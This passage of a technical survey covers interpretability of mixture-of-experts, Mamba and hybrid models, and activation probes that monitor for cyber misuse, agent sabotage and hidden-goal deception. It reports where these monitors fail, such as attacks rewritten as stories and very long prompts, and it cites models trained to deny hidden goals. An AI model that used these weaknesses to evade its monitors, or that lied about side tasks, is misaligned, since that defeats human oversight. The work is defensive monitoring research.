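Whether people can interpret the result depends on how polysemantic the neurons are. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. The example that most strongly activated the best-matching neuron contained the right phrase for close to 0% of phrases in the dense case and 20% in Gemma 4, an MoE model. With transcoder latents instead of neurons, the figure was 76%. So an MoE model's larger number of neurons helps with fine-grained concepts, but a learned dictionary such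 as a transcoder still does better.

### Freezing or explaining the router

The other decision concerns the router. In the four-expert layer from the start of the report, lowering the second entry of the input by 0.05 replaced expert 2 with expert 3. Suppose an earlier latent supplied that 0.05. The table gives the latent's effect on the second entry of the layer's output, again with each expert's output held constant.

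| Treatment of the router | Effect assigned to the latent |
|---|---|
| Freeze the selection and the weights | 0.00 |
| Freeze the selection, let the weights change | 0.03 |
| Let both change | 0.81 |

Attribution graphs already freeze attention, which is a precedent for freezing the router, though Draye and colleagues list it as a limitation. A graph with a frozen router correctly describes what the selected experts did with their input, but it omits anything that acts by changing which experts are selected. If a backdoor's trigger phrase worked by diverting tokens to another expert, the graph would show that expert's output but not how the trigger caused the router to select it.

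Explaining the router means adding its choices to the graph as targets. This is easier than it sounds, since the difference between two experts' scores is linear in the router's input. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their rows in the router's matrix, a latent that writes $f$ pushes the choice towards expert $i$ by

$$f^{\top} J\,(r_i - r_j),$$

the same formula as before with a new direction at the end. RouterInterp's ranking of latents is a one-step version of this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, go back further, splitting each routing decision into contributions from earlier components and repeating the process on those.

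There are too many expert selections to trace them all. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 for each token, eight in each of 48 layers. The formula also doesn't show how switching experts would affect the answer, because that depends on what the rejected expert would have output. A sensible compromise might be to find a circuit with the router frozen, test it with the router free, and trace only the selections that change the answer.

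### First graphs of MoE models

Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary neuron graphs for MoE models. They inspected a few by hand for two Qwen models, one with 256 routed experts per layer and one with 512. In many layers, a single expert dominated, and its neurons had a common theme. The researchers suspect that neurons within such an expert are still polysemantic, and that a combination of a few neurons represents each concept. If so, tracing a fact to one expert would still leave the problem of finding which combination of its neurons represents that fact.

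They measured a third model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, on 23 short prompts that included code, arithmetic and factual questions. Each of its 30 layers has 128 routed experts, eight of them active per token, and a shared expert that always runs. For every layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons and calculated a Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when a single expert has all of it.

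The average was 0.92. Some of this concentration is inevitable because most experts never run on a short prompt. But dividing each neuron's influence equally among the eight experts active on its token gives only 0.62, so inactive experts don't explain all of it. The top two routed experts usually held more than half of the routed influence in a layer, which agrees with the large share that Lu and colleagues found for expert 69. However, 23 prompts is a small sample, and the graphs estimate influence without intervening on the model.

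In most layers, however, the routed experts together had less influence than the shared expert, and in the last five layers pruning removed every routed neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer two explanations: routed experts may matter little in those layers, or the method may underestimate them. The Qwen3 result does not show which is right, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared expert that could replace the routed ones. Lu and colleagues' patching method could help test this. If restoring the routed contributions in Gemma's last five layers recovered part of a corrupted fact, the graphs would be missing experts that the model uses.

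## Misuse probes on Gemini and other mixture-of-experts models

Tracing a computation to one expert is difficult, but it may be unnecessary for a developer who only wants to catch dangerous requests, because a probe on the residual stream reads information regardless of which expert supplied it.

The Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, according to Google's technical report (2025). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used their findings when it deployed misuse probes in the version of Gemini available to users.

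### Combining a million tokens into one score

The probes read the residual stream halfway through the model, which gives one vector $x_j$ for each token. They then have to combine these into a single score for the prompt. The simplest design averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. It first passes each $x_j$ through a small network to get $y_j$, then computes a weighted average:

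$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}}.$$

The vector $q$ sets the weights and $v$ sets the scores. The full design adds up several such averages, each with its own $q$ and $v$.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 labelled examples, nearly all short prompts. They fitted each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and chose the threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. The test set also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which the request sat before, after or between large blocks of code. The table gives error rates in per cent.

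| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

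The first two probes missed most attacks in long prompts because the rest of the prompt diluted the signal. Suppose that 100 tokens of an attack score 10, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average token score is 0.1, so a probe that uses the average flags the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses it. Attention weighting helps, but it also fails when the prompt is long enough. If each attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack receives 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but 1.6% in the long one, and the score falls from 9.4 to −0.8.

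Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a few misleading tokens among a million can then cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but increased the compute needed for training 22-fold.

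The selected probe read the same layer as the ordinary attention probe and was also trained only on short prompts, so the residual stream already contained the information needed to catch long attacks. The ordinary probe failed because of how it combined the tokens. It would combine them the same way on a dense model, so there is no reason to attribute the failure to the mixture-of-experts layers.

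### Accuracy and cost

Kramár and colleagues also combined all the error rates into one weighted figure that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The selected probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because it uses activations the model has already computed.

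Kramár and colleagues give the weight for missed attacks as 5, but their published totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the totals become about 4.2% for the probe, 3.1% for Flash and 4.1% for Pro. The probe is still close to Pro, but further behind Flash.

The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and Flash missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. A combined system that sent Flash only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the total, had a lower estimated error than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

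### When routing could affect the probe

The study shows that probes on an MoE model can be accurate and use little enough compute to deploy. It did not test them on a matched dense version of Gemini, where they might have done better or worse. Kramár and colleagues did run the same probe designs on the dense Gemma-2 9B, and most did well, but the tasks were unrelated, such as classifying news.

There is a good reason to expect routing to matter little. If $h'$ is the residual vector just before an MoE layer adds its output, a linear probe just after that layer computes

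$$w\cdot h = w\cdot h' + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\; w\cdot E_i(x).$$

The probe reads only the total, so it doesn't matter which expert supplied a given part. But the probe works only if different experts write the same concept in roughly the same direction. Training probably encourages this, because later attention layers apply the same weights to every token and would also benefit from a consistent direction. A k-sparse probe inside one expert misses whatever the other experts contribute, so its results depend on which expert handles the concept.

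A residual-stream probe could still fail if an unusual kind of attack activates experts that rarely ran on the probe's training data, because those experts might write the concept in a direction the probe has not learned. When the probe's training set has only a few thousand short prompts, some experts may process very little of its text about cyberattacks.

Changing the routing settings is another risk. In the four-expert layer from the start of the report, the second entry of the residual stream was 0.91 after experts 1 and 2 ran. If a developer ran only expert 1 to save computation, that entry would be 0.50. A probe that applies a threshold of 0.7 to this entry would then stop flagging the token for the same text. Averaging over tokens would hide an occasional change like this, but not one that affects every token. A probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens is more exposed to isolated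 changes. A developer could run a simple check by testing the probe on the same labelled prompts before and after changing the settings.

### A probe for long agent sessions

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on Reflection AI's Beam-501B-A23B. The model's name indicates that it is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token.

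Alfano and colleagues' probe reads the residual stream at one layer, reduces each vector from 5,120 numbers to 64, and feeds these into a small recurrent network. The network updates its memory at every token, so the probe's score can depend on earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. They trained it on sessions in which Beam and other models worked as agents, using tools over many steps. A language model divided the sessions into over a million chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each as harmful or harmless.

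The researchers compared the probe with three language models that read the text. The table shows the results for one of these, Kimi K3, in per cent. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1 | 92.6 |
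| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The probe's large advantage on chunks nearly disappears for whole sessions, so it is mainly better at locating the harm within a session. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, so the first row somewhat overstates its advantage. The comparison is fairer at a stricter threshold, where the probe detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and another text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash, detected 36.8%, with each flagging 1.6% of harmless chunks.

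Some of this advantage may come from the labels. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled by the same procedure as the test set, whereas the text monitors had only a written policy. On a separate set of single requests, the text monitors did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

The memory helped. A version without it detected 50.3% of harmful chunks at the stricter threshold and flagged 1.4% of harmless ones. Chunk detection still declined as the preceding text grew longer, for both the probes and the text monitors. The longest sessions in the main test had about 221,000 tokens, so these results do not show that a recurrent probe would catch an attack hidden among a million tokens. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens.

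With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four GPUs as Beam reduced output by 4.8%. Adding a fifth GPU for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking system had no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could adapt to it would probably do better.

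### Sabotage on dense and MoE models

Neither of these studies compares an MoE model with a dense one from the same family. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it had reason to believe, then tested whether the probes could detect sabotage by AI agents.

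In the main test, SHADE-Arena, each agent had an ordinary task. In half of the runs, its instructions also included a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer "No.", which is a lie if the agent has begun the side task. They did the same with the answer "Yes." and used the difference between the two probe scores.

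Two of the probe designs combined information from six layers and many tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer, and the covariance probe uses the average activations and how they vary together. The table gives the percentage of steps these probes flagged once the side task began, using thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps.

| Model | Design | Active parameters | Axial probe | Covariance probe |
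|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 9 billion | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 27 billion | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | MoE | 10 billion | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MoE | 17 billion | 50.3 | 73.0 |

The better probe for each of the three larger models flagged 73% to 75% of these steps, which shows no sign of a general penalty for MoE. Probes also worked much better on the 122-billion-parameter model than on the dense 9-billion one, although the two models use similar numbers of parameters per token. The axial probe did worse on the largest model but well on the other MoE model, so routing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When the researchers allowed 5% false alarms, the axial probe's detection rate on the largest model rose to 86.3%, close to the 88.9% for the dense 27-billion model.

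This comparison is still uncontrolled because the models differ in size as well as design, and each produced its own runs, so the probes had to detect different actions. Results also vary between MoE models. The best probe flagged 23.2% of side-task steps for Nemotron-3 Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters, and 64.5% for Kimi K3, which belongs to a line of MoE models.

On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the covariance probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. But the instructions containing the side task, which the text monitors did not receive, may have influenced the activations that the probe read. Steps before the side task began counted as innocent, so detecting those instructions alone would not have been enough. False alarms could also be a problem. With a 1% error rate per step, an innocent run of average length (31 steps) would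 have about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

### Deception that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text alone, though not on an MoE model. Their most direct test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model, that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The axial probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions and 0.63 on the worst.

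Another test did include MoE models. The researchers kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. A "Yes." was a lie. The axial probe was close to perfect on every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion parameters, both dense and MoE. But the model's preference between "Yes." and "No." did about as well, so the probe added little to asking these models directly.

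### Do router scores add anything?

A monitor could also read the router's scores, which are far fewer than the entries of the residual stream. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested how informative such scores are in nine MoE models. They gave each model a partly worked problem and asked it to judge whether the latest step was correct. For the eight models whose activations they had recorded, they trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment from those activations.

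| What the probe reads | AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Words in the step | 0.74 |
| Routing weights of the selected experts | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Scores of all experts | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Router's input | 0.84 to 0.92 |

The full scores are clearly informative, but slightly less so than the residual stream. This is expected, because the scores are a linear function of the router's input. For any probe direction $u$,

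$$u\cdot(W_r x) = (W_r^{\top}u)\cdot x,$$

so every linear probe on the scores is equivalent to some linear probe on the router's input. At a single layer, the scores cannot contain anything that the input lacks. They could still be useful as a compact summary when training data is scarce, and scores from several layers could add something to a residual-stream probe at one layer. Combining scores from nine layers was about as good as one residual vector for labelling reasoning steps, as Wang, Fayyaz and Peng found, but neither study measured how much the scores add to a residual-stream probe.

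Du and colleagues also tested whether the models use the information in the scores. They recorded the scores while a model judged one solution and inserted them while it judged another. Let $M$ be the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct". Any disruption can reduce the model's confidence, so a large change in $M$ does not by itself show that the model uses that information. If $M$ is −2 for a correct step and +2 for an incorrect one, an edit that moves both to 0 appears to push each judgement towards the other label, even if the inserted scores contain no information about correctness.

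They therefore kept the solution fixed and compared the effect of scores from an incorrect step with that of scores from a correct step:

$$D = M(\text{scores from incorrect}) - M(\text{scores from correct}).$$

In the example, $D$ is 0. Replacing the scores at every layer changed all nine models' judgements more than random changes of the same size did, but $D$ was reliably above zero only in gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at just one layer, $D$ was reliably above zero in eight of the nine models.

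A monitor can still use a signal that the model does not use, as long as the correlation holds on new inputs. But these experiments concern errors in worked solutions, and router scores may be more or less informative about misuse than about those errors. The next test is to add router scores from several layers to a residual-stream misuse probe and check whether it misses fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

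## Steering, lenses and circuit tracing in Mamba and other recurrent models

A mixture-of-experts layer changes how a transformer processes each token but leaves attention unchanged, while state-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a recurrence. Probes and steering vectors don't depend on attention, but much circuit research does, because attention patterns show which earlier tokens a component takes information from.

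### The state equation

Each channel of a Mamba layer holds a short vector $s_t$, the state, and updates it once per token:

$$s_t = a_t \odot s_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot s_t + d\, x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$, $y_t$ is its output, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The decay $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. The vector $b_t$ controls what the layer writes, and $c_t$ controls what it reads. All three depend on the current token. The decay and the write also share a step size $\Delta_t$:

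$$a_t = \exp(-\Delta_t \lambda), \qquad b_t = \Delta_t\, \beta_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned positive constant and $\beta_t$ is a linear function of the layer's input.

In a toy example, the state has one entry, currently 2, with $\lambda = \beta_t = 1$ and $x_t = -1$. With a step size of 0.1, the new state is 0.905 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.71, so the token has little effect. With a step size of 2, it is 0.135 × 2 − 2 = −1.73, so the token has overwritten most of the old state.

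The residual stream works as it does in a transformer, since every layer reads it and adds an output to it. But a transformer also stores a separate record of each past token, called the KV cache, so a researcher can delete one token's record or stop one token from reading another. In Mamba, all the tokens contribute to the same state. It is still possible to calculate how much token $r$ contributed to the output at token $t$,

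$$c_t \cdot (a_t \odot a_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot a_{r+1} \odot b_r)\, x_r,$$

and this acts somewhat like an attention weight. However, $x_r$ already mixes neighbouring tokens, because each layer applies a short convolution over the last few tokens before it updates the state.

### Early tests of steering, lenses and probes

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was one of the first tests of transfer, covering steering, the tuned lens and probes on Mamba and RWKV.

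Paulo and colleagues steered models with the usual difference in means, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and survival instinct. Steering changed the probability of the target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and at most 0.20 in BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text. Several behaviours, including refusal, barely changed in either model. The larger RWKV-v5 7B responded less than Llama-2-7B-chat on some behaviours, but more consistently. These figures are the largest effects over all layers, so they probably overstate the effect of steering at a single layer chosen in advance.

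The researchers also steered the recurrent state by adding a difference between average states to it. This worked, and combining it with ordinary steering worked slightly better than either method alone, though the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The state persists from token to token, so one edit can affect a whole answer. For example, after a single edit at the end of the prompt, RWKV wrote a story in French about dogs.

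The tuned lens is a tool for seeing what a model would predict if it stopped at an early layer. Its simpler predecessor, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ directly to the residual vector $h_\ell$. But earlier layers may represent the prediction in a different form, so the tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U.$$

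Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce predictions, so at early layers the lenses tend to return the current token, which could be mistaken for a prediction.

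The probe test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". The table shows the average AUROC over eleven tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

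| Probe | Mamba-2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Mamba's averages were slightly higher on all three, but scores varied widely between tasks. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment in Mamba but close to chance on squaring and modular addition. It also did badly on those two tasks in BTLM, so the tasks explain the failures better than the recurrence does. A separate detector for the model's "Bob" mode did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM (0.82 compared with 0.85, using the same type of probe).

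This is good evidence that tools for reading or editing the residual stream transfer to recurrent models. It provides little evidence about circuits, which Paulo and colleagues did not study.

### Facts and circuits in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. They took 400 facts, such as the sport Michael Jordan played, and replaced the subject with another, such as Pelé. They then copied activations from the run with the original subject into the run with the new one, one location at a time.

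In both models, this restored the original answer in two places: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The roles of the components carry over less well than these locations. In the transformer, the feed-forward networks matter mainly at the subject and attention mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba's state-space outputs also matter mainly at the end, but no component has a strong effect only at the subject.

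Sharma and colleagues also edited facts in Mamba using ROME, a method that inserts a fact by adding the product of two vectors to one weight matrix. In transformers, ROME edits a feed-forward matrix. Mamba does not have one, so they edited three other matrices instead, and each gave good results over a range of early to middle layers. The matrix that writes the layer's output to the residual stream gave the best results.

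Attention knock-out was harder to adapt. In a transformer, it stops information from passing from one token to another. Mamba's convolution and the nonlinearity after it make it difficult to block a single pair of tokens, so the researchers stopped a token from passing information to any later token. The results showed a pattern similar to that in transformers, but this method could not isolate the information that the last token receives from the subject.

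Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the circuit behind one small task. The prompt names three people and then begins a sentence in which two of them give something to the third, whose name the model should supply. In Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers, most of the evidence pointed to layer 39. That layer's convolution moves information about each name one token forward, and its state then carries the names to the end of the prompt.

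To test this, they computed the average input to layer 39's state for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but they worked much less well at positions where a name is repeated. This suggests that layer 39 receives different representations for first and repeated mentions, which is useful because the correct answer is the name that appears only once.

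Automatic circuit discovery also worked, including the gradient shortcut, because it needs only a residual stream that adds up the layers' outputs. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports a similar concentration for another simple task, continuing a repeated sequence, where patching layer 17 of a Mamba model had by far the largest effect. This early work all used short, templated prompts and models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that a single layer dominates in larger models or on ordinary text.

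### Steering through bottlenecks

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, instead used steering to improve the model's general performance. They looked for a layer that forces a lot of information through few parameters, and chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M because its weights showed an unusual spike in entropy, a measure of how widely activity spreads.

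Within that layer, they found that 668 of the 768 activation subspaces varied strongly with the step size $\Delta_t$. They set each one to zero and measured the change in next-token accuracy. They then multiplied the 435 most important subspaces by 5 and another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2. They chose these factors using general text and kept them fixed for every benchmark.

The improvement averaged 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. The table shows average percentage scores on three tasks from RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts.

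| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 85.1 | 86.8 |

The gain is much smaller for the two larger models, which also had less room to improve. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. It reports an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba but a largest gain of only 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, perhaps because it mixes relative gains with percentage points. A separate comparison shows no gain on IFEval, where the score is 72.5% both before and after steering. The unsteered 130-million-parameter model also reaches 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents. The researchers cut these documents to 256 tokens, so the scores are not comparable with results published elsewhere.

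The word "bottleneck" is also questionable, since the method amplifies 590 of the 768 subspaces. The choice of layer seems to matter, because steering the neighbouring layers lowered IFEval accuracy to between 59% and 69%. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, that did better on long texts. But they changed several parts together, so its success is weak evidence for their diagnosis.

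### One behaviour and several sets of heads

Transformers tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries little information. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar effect in Mamba, called the state sink. At boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line, the step size $\Delta_t$ is unusually large, so these tokens write strongly to the state.

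In the original Mamba, every channel has its own step size. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one step size. Jiang and Zhang selected as "specialists" the heads whose step size responded strongly to the start of a text but not to other boundaries. A simpler rule, taking the heads with the highest activation, gave a second set of the same size. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both.

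They then silenced each set and compared the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from silencing the same number of random heads. The loss is in nats, so an increase of 1 divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | Top-activation heads | Specialists, without shared heads | Top-activation heads, without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
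| 1.3B, after start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that a probe can find a circuit but not *the* circuit. The last two columns support a narrower version of this claim. The bottom row is the only one where both sets still do more damage than random heads once the shared heads are removed. In the other three rows, one set gets its whole advantage over random heads from the 11 or 13 heads it shares with the other set.

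Silencing heads also shows that the behaviour depends on them, not that they are enough to produce it. If two separate circuits could each do the whole job, removing one should do little harm because the other would still work. The large losses here fit better with one larger circuit, with each selection rule finding part of it. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the first set of heads found as complete. This is easy to check by selecting heads with a second rule and silencing the ones that the two sets do not share.

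A second result, at least as important for monitoring, is that the step size used to select the specialist heads explains very little of what they do. Changing the part of the step size that depends on the input altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, silencing them also cut its success at finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text from 30 out of 30 to zero.

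Jiang and Zhang did not find the same overlapping structure in four Pythia transformers or in the original Mamba. They suspect that sharing one step size across a head forces it to handle several kinds of boundary, although Mamba-2 differs from the original in other ways too. Redundancy in general is well known in transformers, though. The study that introduced the indirect-object task found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when researchers disable the main ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that removing any one of about half the layers in either Mamba-370M or GPT-2 Small had little effect on the same task. So a circuit found in a transformer needs the same check.

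### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Most large models with recurrent layers also keep some attention. Jamba, an early example with 52 billion parameters, combines Mamba, attention and experts, with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer, according to the survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025). The Qwen3.5 family uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Its larger models, including the two MoE models from the sabotage tests, also have experts. Probes succeeded on those two models, which is evidence that residual-stream probes can work on models that combine recurrent layers, attention and experts.

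A hybrid model has two memories, the KV cache and the recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read some context, erased one of the two memories, and then asked a question.

The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item from the context when they had only the KV cache, and none of it when they had only the recurrent state. Following instructions about style depended mostly on the recurrent state. When the context said to answer in a particular language, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the KV cache. In one example, a model with only the KV cache correctly named French as the requested language and then answered in English.

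Erasing a memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the fact from the first context and the language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a compatible division in Qwen3.5, where attention matters more for retrieval and the recurrent layers matter more for predicting ordinary text. A researcher who studied only attention in such a model could find where an instruction is stored and still miss what makes the model follow it. The tests covered language and persona, and would be worth repeating with safety instructions, such as a rule to refuse certain requests.

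Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tracked how a model retrieves a fact across its layers. Suppose a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office. To say where the ball is, the model must first work out "Alice". They copied the residual vector at the last token from this run into a run on another story, where Alice is in the garden. If the answer moves towards "garden", the vector carried "Alice", but if it moves towards "office", the vector already carried the final answer.

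They did this at every layer of twelve dense and hybrid models. In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion from "Alice" to the place, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. After the conversion, copying the vector was much less effective at producing "garden", but a probe could still read "Alice" from it, so the probe was clearly detecting information that the model had largely finished using.

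The recurrent layers after the last attention layer can sometimes look up facts as well. In Mamba-2, the state is a matrix $M_t$, and each token writes a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$:

$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = M_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{r \le t} \Big(\prod_{j=r+1}^{t} a_j\Big)(q_t \cdot k_r)\, v_r.$$

The query $q_t$ retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. Kale and colleagues replaced these late states with ones from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. The replacement raised the odds of Alice's new location in four of seven hybrid models, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the others. The remaining three models showed no such effect, and neither design nor training data explained the difference.

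A shift in the odds of this size usually did not change the model's top answer, so a test that counts only correct answers would not detect it. This may explain the apparent conflict with the zero accuracy that Afendulev and colleagues found for recurrent memory. The studies also used different models.

One of the four, Granite-4.0-H-Small, also has experts, so rerouting in its later layers may have contributed to the measured effect.

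### A dictionary for the recurrent state

An ordinary SAE describes vectors, but each token writes a matrix, the outer product $k_t v_t^{\top}$, to the state of a Mamba-2 or Qwen3.5 layer. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained SAEs whose dictionary entries are also outer products of two vectors, so that one entry can stand in for one token's write.

The main test replaced a write in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active dictionary entry. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the model's prediction was closer to the original after this replacement than after deleting the write. The figure for Mamba-2-370M was 88.1%. But deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In two of the three Qwen layers tested, the typical error with the replacement was more than 70% as large as with deletion, and in the third it was 37%.

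The entries can also be used to steer the model. For words that the model ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next token, Young wrote a matching direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. The chosen word then appeared in every continuation, compared with a third before. Paulo and colleagues had already steered states in 2024, although Young describes his result as the first steering of a recurrent memory to his knowledge.

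The method has not scaled well so far. In Qwen3.5-4B, replacing a write with a dictionary entry did no better than chance. When the SAE was retrained from a different random start, fewer than 1% of its entries closely matched the original ones. An entry with a convincing label may reflect only one of many possible ways to divide up the state, so researchers should check that a conclusion holds after retraining before relying on it.

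## Groups of co-firing neurons in spiking image classifiers

A spiking neural network also carries a state from one step to the next, but each neuron keeps its own state and sends only spikes to other neurons. Engineers build these networks mainly to save energy on neuromorphic chips. Most interpretability research on spiking networks uses image classifiers with far fewer parameters than the large language models above.

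### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

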